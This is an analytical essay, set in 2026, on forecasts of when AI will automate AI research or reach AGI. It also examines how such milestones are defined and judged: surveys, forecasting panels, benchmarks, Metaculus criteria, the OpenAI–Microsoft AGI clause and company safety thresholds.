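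In November the project brought its dates forward again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on unusually deep access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

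All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which could replace the best human researchers, in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028, so some of their median dates fall in 2027 and others fall later.

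The November forecast of a SAR in 2027 implies an AC by then too, because a company that would choose AI over the world's best researchers is unlikely to give up AI to keep its programmers. This makes two of the August medians for the AC obsolete, Lifland's of January 2030 and Halstead's of January 2029.

The project compared several ways of dating the SAR:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
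| Extend the speedup that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7x speedup | February 2027 |

The last method starts with many simulated futures, each with different settings, and discards those that don't match METR's estimate. This lets the forecasters use the new evidence without rebuilding the model. But the observed result was so unlikely under the original settings that the model's structure may be wrong, and filtering cannot fix that. The forecasters looked for such errors but came to no strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller speedup of 1.2x in May, the predicted date of the SAR moved later.

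The agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. Outsiders can't check much of the crucial data because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Karthik Tadepalli, who had earlier written an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people have updated too quickly. One of his objections is that growth in computing power for experiments may explain much of the acceleration. METR found that growth in computing power for training was not a big factor, but it did not rule out growth in computing power for experiments. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast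 as usual without any extra help from AI, according to a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. A company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more computing power for experiments.

Tadepalli also doubts the speedups that employees report. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work, and the figure reached 12x in October. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculates that even a 7x speedup would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such tradeoffs, the median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3x.

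The two surveys measure slightly different things. OpenAI's question compares the newest AI with an older model, not with working without AI, so 1.3x understates the total uplift. Still, the gap between the figures is large enough to move the forecast by more than two years. If we treat both as coding uplift and put them into Kokotajlo's August formula, starting in October, 12x gives an AC in February 2027 and 1.3x gives one in April 2029.

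The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between these two. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development down.

### Dates that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's forecasters assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so their dates aren't predictions of what will happen if governments or companies intervene. The forecasters weren't clear about this assumption until August. Before then, some of them were making it while the project's documentation implied the opposite.

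The model can estimate the effect of particular interventions. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that applying this wait to every incremental improvement from January 2027 would delay the SAR by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months.

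Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the first stage by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up throughout. It also delayed training its next model by six weeks, but research continues in the meantime. The project's median estimate is that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

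These delays are far smaller than the uncertainty in the forecasts. A long international pause, which the project favors, would cause a much longer delay. Someone who thinks such a pause is likely could accept everything in the model and still expect a SAR well after 2027.

### What researchers say when asked

A survey relies on the judgment of many people who know the field instead of on a model. The best known is the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In early 2026, it was still the most recent large survey that Sarma and colleagues could cite in their review for RAND. The survey's estimates were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor.

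Each survey respondent gave three points on a probability curve. Half gave the number of years until a milestone was 10%, 50% and 90% likely (the "fixed-probabilities" format). The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years (the "fixed-years" format). The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

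The question's format made a big difference to the forecasts for HLMI. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that when the survey asked when HLMI would be 50% likely, the median raw answer was 20 years. When it asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years, the median was only 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. Curves fitted to the answers put the 50% point at 17 years for the first format and 34 years for the second.

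A respondent asked when something becomes 50% likely is given a fairly high probability and has to name a year, while one given a fixed year can say that the event is unlikely by then. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The 2047 date therefore lies between two sets of answers that differ by about 17 years, even though similar people were asked about the same event.

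Thinking about particular jobs first may also have made full automation of labor seem further away. Before the question about full automation, respondents were asked when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The HLMI question had no such introduction, and it included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

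Adamczewski also shows that the forecast depends heavily on how the responses are analyzed. A minority who are very confident that a milestone will arrive soon raises the mean of the respondents' probabilities, but how extreme they are doesn't affect the median. One large group of respondents thinks full automation of labor by 2100 is almost certain and another thinks it is almost impossible, so an average in the middle describes hardly anyone's view.

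Adamczewski's own analysis combines the HLMI and full-automation questions and uses medians. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining the questions avoids choosing the more dramatic one for a headline, but the result is not a forecast of either event. His advice to report a range instead of a single year is easier to accept, because the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

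Researchers' opinions can also change quickly. Their forecast for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then jumped 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the year to 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The 2023 answers are now three years old. In that survey, researchers estimated that AI was 27 years away from solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

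### Panels and public platforms

A standing panel can track such changes because it questions the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute polls its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

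Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median member of each group considered 80% likely. Because the Institute asks for that probability separately, forecasters who doubt that AGI will arrive this century don't have to express their doubt by giving a very late year.

The panel also forecast a more concrete milestone for autonomous agency, an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median expert expected AI to reach it by 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a working week. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, Astra's 80% horizon is roughly eight hours, which suggests that AI had reached or nearly reached the experts' 2030 milestone by November 2026.

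The panel's views have changed much less than those of the AI Futures Project. In the first and eighth waves, the Institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rate on a ten-level scale of technological importance, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Over nine months, the average expert's answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the people who answered both times stayed within a point of their first answer. This stability could mean that the panel had already taken most of the evidence into account, or that people were repeating their earlier answers. The eighth wave ended six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so the panel could not have taken that report into account.

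On a public platform such as Metaculus, anyone can forecast and change an estimate at any time, and the site combines the answers. Platforms therefore reflect news faster than panels do. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for Metaculus-style definitions of AGI, even those that include a robotics test, have fallen from 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. These definitions are narrower than the Institute's, so a date of around 2030 doesn't contradict the panel's 2050.

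People who volunteer for a forecasting exercise may also have unusual views. In a 2025 exercise described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median participant expected HLMI in 2030. But that exercise defined HLMI as AI better than humans at every *cognitive* task, whereas Grace and colleagues' definition includes physical tasks. The 17-year gap between the two HLMI medians is therefore due partly to the different definitions, partly to who answered, and partly to the two years between the polls.

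### What people at AI companies say

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. By September 2026, people at these companies disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived, as the dispute between Greg Brockman and Shane Legg showed.

Other recent statements are about automating AI research rather than AGI, and they tend to say "close" without giving a year. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research." John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, added that the companies were very close to AI that beats the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Amodei's essay of November 30, as Lifland quotes it, says that AI cannot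 yet build its own successors "without any human intervention and understanding" but may soon be able to.

Anthropic was more precise in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Cotra reports that the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy. The policy sets that threshold at capabilities advancing twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows Anthropic had already crossed it. The threshold is well short of a SAR, since researchers could be working at twice the old pace and still be indispensable.

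Company leaders know things outsiders don't, such as how well their unreleased models perform. They also have reasons to sound optimistic, because an early date attracts investors and staff. A filing for investors is probably more reliable than an interview, since a company can get into legal trouble for misleading them. But companies also use these filings to warn of everything that might go wrong, and "may imminently" doesn't give a probability.

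Kokotajlo and colleagues give some weight to the views of company researchers. In their April update, they noted that some researchers they respect expected automated research even sooner than they themselves did. They reasoned that if nobody inside the companies had expected an AC by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do expect it must count slightly in its favor.

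News reports can make these statements sound more certain than they are. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) states in its headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which is the early end of a range. Readers can also confuse the median with the mode, the single most likely year. *AI 2027* was named after the mode, and its authors' medians were somewhat later.

For example, a forecaster might give an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spread the rest over later years. The mode is 2027, and the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%.

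### How much of the spread is real disagreement?

| Forecast | Stage | Asked or published | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | November 2026 | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | November 2026 | 2027 or later (35–65% before 2028) |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | September 2026 | 2028 |
| AI Futures Project's 2025 exercise | AI better at every cognitive task | 2025 | 2030 |
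| METR's simpler model | 99% automation of AI research | February 2026 | About 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | Spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | Spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues | HLMI | 2023 | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Full automation of labor | 2023 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the last two rows comes from the difference in the questions, because Grace and colleagues asked the same population of researchers at the same time. Most of the gap between the SAR and full automation of labor could also disappear if everyone forecast the same event. The SAR forecast is about replacing researchers at a single company, while full automation of labor covers every occupation, including manual ones such as plumbing.

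The gap between TED-AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI is much harder to explain by their definitions. Both are about cognitive work, and TED-AI requires more skill, since it has to match top experts instead of beating a 90th-percentile professional. Yet the AI Futures Project dates TED-AI roughly 20 years earlier, when the definitions alone would put it later.

Some parts of the Institute's definition do make its forecast date later. Its AGI must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labor and win a vote of the panel. If the first TED-AI cost 50 times as much as a person and running costs fell tenfold every two years, as the Second Thoughts post assumes, it would take two more years to meet the price limit. The Institute's panelists may also have allowed for regulation, war or a deliberate pause, which the AI Futures Project leaves out of its forecast. These differences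 could plausibly account for several years of the gap, or more if panelists expected a long pause, but probably not for most of it.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the step from automated AI research to everything else. The project's model treats TED-AI as one more achievement of AI research, so faster research would make it arrive sooner. Tadepalli points out that people who expect AGI much later usually reject this link. Like Narayanan, they think AI will need data from other kinds of work. METR's report isn't evidence against their view, because it covers only the speed of Anthropic's research. Someone could accept that a SAR will arrive in 2027 and still expect AI lawyers and managers to take until 2045.

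Members of the AI Futures Project also disagree with each other, giving chances of 35% to 65% for the same deadline. They use the same model and the same definition of TED-AI, so different definitions can't be the cause. Sarma and colleagues say more generally that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

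Short-term results have not yet shown whether earlier or later forecasts of HLMI are right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted that year's developments about as well as people who expected it later. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree about whether large benchmark gains will lead to large real-world effects, and they could agree on every test score for the next year without resolving that disagreement.

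## Who decides that a stage has been reached, and on what evidence?

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published the annual *State of AI Report*, which contains nine predictions for the next 12 months. The last is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that it is the only one of the nine without a definition. Benaich grades the report's predictions strictly a year later, and he judges a prediction with several conditions on all of them, not just the easiest. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions for him to check.

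Even a careful definition needs someone to apply it. For AI milestones, people have relied on test scores, lists of conditions, panel votes, a contract between two companies, and the judgment of the companies that build the systems.

### Test scores

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ordinary professional work. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, and cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. In October 2025 the best models' finished work was approaching the experts' in quality.

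According to Epoch AI, by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched the experts on this benchmark and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them, yet the economic effects of AI remained small. Epoch had expected this benchmark, if any, to give early warning of job automation. Its explanation is that developers want to run nearly all benchmarks quickly, often and automatically, so they choose tidy tasks with a clear end.

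To see what such tests miss, an Epoch researcher gave AI agents three tasks from his own job. One agent rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of its numbers were wrong. Another wrote an article that still had so many small errors after about forty comments from the researcher that he preferred to start again. A third had to copy a finished article into a newsletter platform, and it copied the main text but invented the footnotes. That task and the other publishing steps take the researcher about two hours. Agents have improved since, but none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task in Epoch's November tests.

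Parity on GDPval also did not mean that a model could do a job alone. When Patwardhan and colleagues considered how much time and money AI might save, they assumed human oversight. A job can still need a person even after AI can do every task listed for it. Epoch's staff, for example, used to prepare for podcasts mainly by writing questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions, the hard part of the job would become asking good follow-ups during the conversation, a task nobody had listed.

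Two further problems affect even a well-chosen test. One is contamination, which happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions without memorized answers, but its training data included the answers to 30% of the test and it can reproduce them all. If it solves 60% of the remaining questions, it scores 72%, which is 12 points higher than it would have scored without contamination.

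The other problem is saturation, when models score so high on a test that their scores no longer show which is better. On a 200-question test, chance alone can move a score near 95% by about three points either way, so 97% against 95% is weak evidence that one model is better. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that researchers have documented contamination in many widely used tests.

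A score also depends on the software around the model, often called a harness. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results on a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next.

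Both scores are valid. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so it is better for comparing models, while the other is better for finding out what Astra can do. But someone who had set "90% on ARC-AGI-3" as a milestone without naming a harness would now have to decide whether AI had reached it.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a broader objection by independent researchers that Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimized prompts. That objection doesn't explain the gap on ARC-AGI-3, because the second harness mainly lets the model keep its own reasoning. However, ARC Prize itself warns that a near-perfect score on the test would not prove a system is AGI.

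### Lists of conditions

The forecasting platform Metaculus tries to cover a wider range of abilities by combining several tests. It has two well-known questions about AGI, one for "weakly general" AI and one for a stronger version, and each requires a single system to meet all four of its conditions. The prediction market Manifold lists the stronger version's conditions in its copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

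| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and language | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a set of questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
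| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, with one answer each |
| Acting | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions a person could read |

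(A Turing test asks judges to tell a machine from a person in conversation. The Winograd challenge uses sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where working out what "it" means takes common sense.)

The question resolves on the date the last condition is met, so one odd condition can delay it. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick said in February 2026 that AI had met every condition for weakly general AI except the Atari game. He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. That June, Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, but the remaining condition requires *Montezuma's Revenge*. Companies have little reason to spend money on that 1984 game because no customer wants their models to play it.

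The Ferrari model could cause a longer delay. In February 2026 robots could not assemble IKEA furniture without a person to drive the screws, and a scale model has much smaller parts. An AI could do every desk job in the economy and still fail this condition. The question's author may have wanted this, since the condition makes "general" include physical work, but it also ties the date to one rather specialized hand skill.

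The adversarial Turing test has a different flaw. A judge can ask for something that AI companies train their models to refuse. A person would probably answer and the model wouldn't, so the model would fail because of its maker's policy rather than a lack of ability.

The question resolves as soon as there is a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the conditions, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. A company could therefore settle the question with an announcement, without ever building the car, if Metaculus found the announcement credible.

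Even the wording of the question differs between copies. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy from March 2026, when the median forecast was September 2032. That copy requires an average of 90% on the Hendrycks questions but doesn't include the 75% minimum for each subject found in Manifold's version. A system that scored 97% on nearly every subject and 70% on one would therefore pass under the first wording but fail under Manifold's.

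### Votes

The Forecasting Research Institute leaves its AGI question to a majority vote of its panelists. A vote can deal with cases that nobody foresaw when writing the question. The panelists will have to estimate whether a system meets the question's definition of AGI, because nobody is going to test it on 90% of the useful tasks in every desk occupation.

An earlier question to the same panel shows that a forecast of a vote is easy to misread. The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer was 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one. The Institute's report initially presented these figures as the chances that each scenario would happen.

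A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned this in November 2025. The blogger titotal agreed, discussed the problem with the Institute and published a full explanation of the error. The figures were expected vote shares, not probabilities. An election forecaster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and put the chance of winning at 90%. Similarly, a panelist could be almost certain that the moderate scenario would get the most votes and still expect 23% of colleagues to choose the rapid one. The panelists' probabilities cannot be calculated from their expected vote shares alone.

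A second, smaller error arose because the closest of three scenarios may still not be close to what happens. If AI in 2030 were excellent at mathematics but hopeless at writing novels, the rapid scenario might get the most votes even though half of it had not come true.

The Institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question avoids the main error because it asks for dates and probabilities, but the answers are still forecasts of what a panel will say. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035, but thinks most of the panel will deny it until 2040, should answer 2040.

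### A contract worth billions

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a commercial reason to agree on what AGI was, because under their partnership Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the two companies tried to make this condition workable.

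In 2019 OpenAI said it would license only its "pre-AGI technologies", but the definition of AGI in its charter is hard to enforce in a contract. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, a 2023 agreement instead used a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

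Accountants can apply a profit test, but it measures a company's market as much as its AI. If five companies all had AGI, competition might keep any of them from earning $100 billion. A company with no competitors might earn that much from a system that could do only a few jobs very well. The test was also less objective than it sounds, because someone would have had to estimate the *ability* to generate the profits.

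In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. This made sense because OpenAI would gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

The companies changed the terms again in April 2026, before the panel ever had to rule. Under the new terms, set out in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft has a non-exclusive license through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. The companies had tried a broad definition, a sum of money and a panel before settling on fixed dates.

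### Companies judging themselves

AI companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed the thresholds in their safety policies. Their thresholds for automated AI research differ a good deal. Anthropic reaches its threshold if its pace of progress doubles from its earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its highest threshold at either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress fast enough to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's framework, as of September 2025, included a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost.

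A company could cross Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's. In 2026 it was unclear whether Anthropic had reached even its own. The company said it might soon do so and Cotra thought it already had, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the usual pace includes values above and below the threshold. Anthropic could therefore decide either way without contradicting the evidence.

Sarma and colleagues think that AI companies are in the best position to measure how far AI has automated their research, and want them to agree on a standard method. They recognize that no company wants to be the first to share its figures, because these could help competitors or attract regulators. They suggest voluntary commitments across the industry, or agreements to share information that governments help to arrange. If companies share nothing, outsiders will have to guess from indirect signs.

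Executives have been even less precise about AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined the claims Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang made after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither he nor Huang gave a definition, test or threshold.

The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem within days of Brockman's remarks, and the announcement must have made his remarks sound more plausible. But the proof came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped formalize and verify it. The proof is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI can build but weaker evidence about the system Brockman called AGI.

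### When the standard moves

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, describes a familiar cycle. Someone proposes a task that seems to require intelligence, such as chess, and someone else writes a program that does it. Because everybody can see how the program works, they decide that the task never required intelligence and propose another one. *A Definition of AGI* likewise calls the term AGI "a constantly moving goalpost". It proposes a percentage score based on a fixed set of abilities, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

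Changing the standard is sometimes justified. GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, but it lacked the memory and reliability to practice law. People who had treated the exam as a measure of legal skill learned that it was a poor one, and they were right to replace it. Keeping a standard's wording but changing its meaning after seeing the result is harder to defend. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down in advance what a pass would prove and what it would leave open.

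Standards can also become easier to meet. In January 2026 Cotra gave AI only about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish that year. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions. She announced that AI had beaten her prediction, and several people replied that agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the papers. In Planned Obsolescence she accepts that this makes the outcome ambiguous, but thinks AI has met the prediction in spirit, because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. That is probably a fair description of what she meant in January, but her written prediction required a publishable paper.

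Cotra had two AI models, Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol, do much of the scoring, and their answers sometimes differed. Fable answered that an AI had probably already organized a child's birthday party without anyone documenting it. Sol disagreed, and Cotra leaned toward Sol's answer. Fable also answered at first that AI had made a coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph prompt, but when Cotra asked the models for examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Asking for examples would have exposed the same mistake by a human judge.

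### Hidden help and lucky attempts

Cotra also predicted that AI would make a simple story game from a one-paragraph prompt. Sellers on the game store Steam advertise several such games as almost entirely made by AI, and both models counted this as a success. Cotra suspects that most of the games took more human work than writing one paragraph. Buyers can't tell from a game how much human work went into it, just as viewers can't tell from a video whether someone is steering a robot, or biologists from an enzyme how much guidance the AI that found it received.

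Help can also be built into the software. In one project, agents played the strategy game *Slay the Spire 2* with a harness highly optimized for that game. They won 6 of 10 attempts at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 attempts two levels higher. Cotra's prediction allowed only a general-purpose harness, so even much better results would not have counted. Without that condition, a judge would have had to decide how much of each win to credit to the people who built the harness.

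Another common problem is that a best performance can look like a normal one. Metaculus's stronger question requires a system that can "reliably" pass its Turing test, but a single demonstration is enough. One success is also enough for the Ferrari task. A robot that succeeds in only 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 tries, and a 95% chance in 60. If its makers publish only the best attempt, the video will look the same as one of a robot that never fails.

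For many uses, an agent's failures matter more than its best attempt. While the agent in Epoch's test was copying the article into the newsletter platform, its cursor hovered over the publish button. The footnotes were still wrong, and the newsletter had more than ten thousand subscribers. The researcher was watching, and the article did not go out.

### A stage nobody tries to reach

AI can also reach a stage without anyone demonstrating it. Cotra warns in Planned Obsolescence that this could happen with adequacy in AI research, because no company would hand over its research to agents that could barely manage it. Similarly, AI agents might already be able to plan a birthday party, but perhaps only with more setup and expense than any parent would accept, so the lack of an example is weak evidence that they can't. The lack of an example is stronger evidence that they can't plan a wedding,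 because people pay a lot for wedding planners. If an AI could do the job, somebody would probably be selling the service, and Cotra thinks she would have heard about it. A judge who finds no examples of a milestone should therefore consider whether anyone had a reason to attempt it before concluding that AI hasn't reached it.

The only direct test for AI research would be for a company to leave a team of agents alone with one research program for a few months and see whether they made any progress. That would take computing power the company would rather use on its best researchers' ideas. Success would also not show that agents could run the whole field, where they would have to keep choosing new directions after the first program ended. But a quick failure would support Cotra's guess that agents left alone would soon get stuck.

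### Was Claude Opus 4.5 already AGI?

Many of these problems appeared in a dispute at the start of 2026. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra and others who worry about catastrophic risks from AI disagreed. She said that Opus 4.5 could not do some useful things that people could, such as run a vending machine at a profit. She thought that agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and flexible long-term memory, and that better prompts or software around the model would not fix this.

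How much the vending machine counts against Opus 4.5 depends on the definition. Cotra also quotes Wikipedia's, which requires AI to match people at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, so a few clear failures at ordinary tasks are enough to show that a system doesn't meet it. OpenAI's definition covers only "most economically valuable work", so a system could fail at hundreds of jobs and still qualify. To show that Opus 4.5 didn't meet it, someone would have to compare the total value of the work it could do with that of the work it couldn't.

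Cotra's point about learning and memory is stronger because it applies to nearly every job. OpenAI's definition also requires "highly autonomous" systems. An agent that does single tasks better than an expert but loses track of a project after a few days doesn't meet that condition in most jobs.

The formal ways of judging would not have settled the matter. GDPval results supported Ball, since a competing model had matched the experts at around the same time, but the Metaculus question supported Cotra, because nobody had shown Opus 4.5 assembling a model car. That January, the Microsoft agreement provided for an expert panel, but the panel could only have verified a declaration by OpenAI about its own technology, and Opus 4.5 came from Anthropic.

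Cotra didn't think the dispute was worth winning. She writes that the term "practically begs to be watered down" and that she tries not to use it. She proposed her milestone of a self-sufficient AI population partly because she and Ball's side would be unlikely to disagree about whether it had already happened. They could then argue about when it would happen, which is more useful.

In September, Brockman and Huang made much the same claim as Ball about a much more capable model but, unlike Ball, didn't name a definition. People again argued over what the word meant.

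### Better criteria and what they cost

Second Thoughts proposes four rules. A milestone should be clear and easy to evaluate. It should indicate a real effect on the economy and society. It should measure the ability people care about, instead of a convenient substitute such as an exam. Nobody should be able to meet it with a trick or a fluke.

The last rule exists because of cases such as *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book by a simple program called Racter. It technically counted as a published book by a computer, but it was mostly nonsense that people read because a computer had written it. The post's milestone for scientific discovery excludes such stunts by requiring results that would be publishable or useful whoever had produced them. It also excludes specialized programs such as AlphaFold, and requires several results in different fields. This delays the judgment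 that the milestone has been reached, because the first real discovery will look like a possible fluke until others follow.

A less obvious problem with measuring AI on real work is that using the AI changes which work is left. Suppose an open-source software project has 1,000 unsolved problems, and a new AI can solve 400 of them. Once programmers have used it to solve those 400, anyone who tests it on the remaining 600 will find that it can solve none. The post calls such milestones "self-polluting". The same thing happens with freelance jobs and job descriptions, because people move on to work that AI can't yet do. One remedy is to count how many *solved* problems AI solved without help, but that figure arrives late and doesn't measure what any particular model can do.

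A private or frequently replaced test reduces contamination. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, tests that software generates as the model takes them, and question sets under strict access controls. They want institutions outside the AI companies to run these tests, and public and charitable funders to pay for them. Continually writing good questions is expensive. Outsiders also can't check whether secret questions are fair, and a test that changes every month is harder to use for a ten-year forecast.

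Epoch AI would instead accept less rigor and have people in many occupations regularly try AI on their own work and judge whether they would use the result. This avoids the tidy tasks that made GDPval misleading, but the judgments are subjective. A demanding editor and a relaxed one could report different dates for the same model. The results also depend on how well each person uses AI. Epoch's researcher spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each of his three tasks, and says some people could probably get much more out of the same tools.

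When a stage bundles several conditions, requiring most of them instead of all stops one condition from holding up the rest. The AGI Society recounts that the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and agreed to treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. A system with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would have a 35% chance of passing all ten but a 93% chance of passing at least eight. The drawback is that a system can fail its two hardest tasks and still pass overall. If only two tasks in such a bundle were physical, for example, a system with no physical ability could pass.

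Cotra advises describing the consequence that made the ability worth forecasting. Phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" mean different things to different people, while machines that keep running after the last human has died are easy to picture. Such a milestone exposes real disagreements, but it is useless as an early warning by itself, and nobody can test it directly. A judge would have to infer whether it had been reached from how many people the AI industry still needed and how hard they would be to replace.

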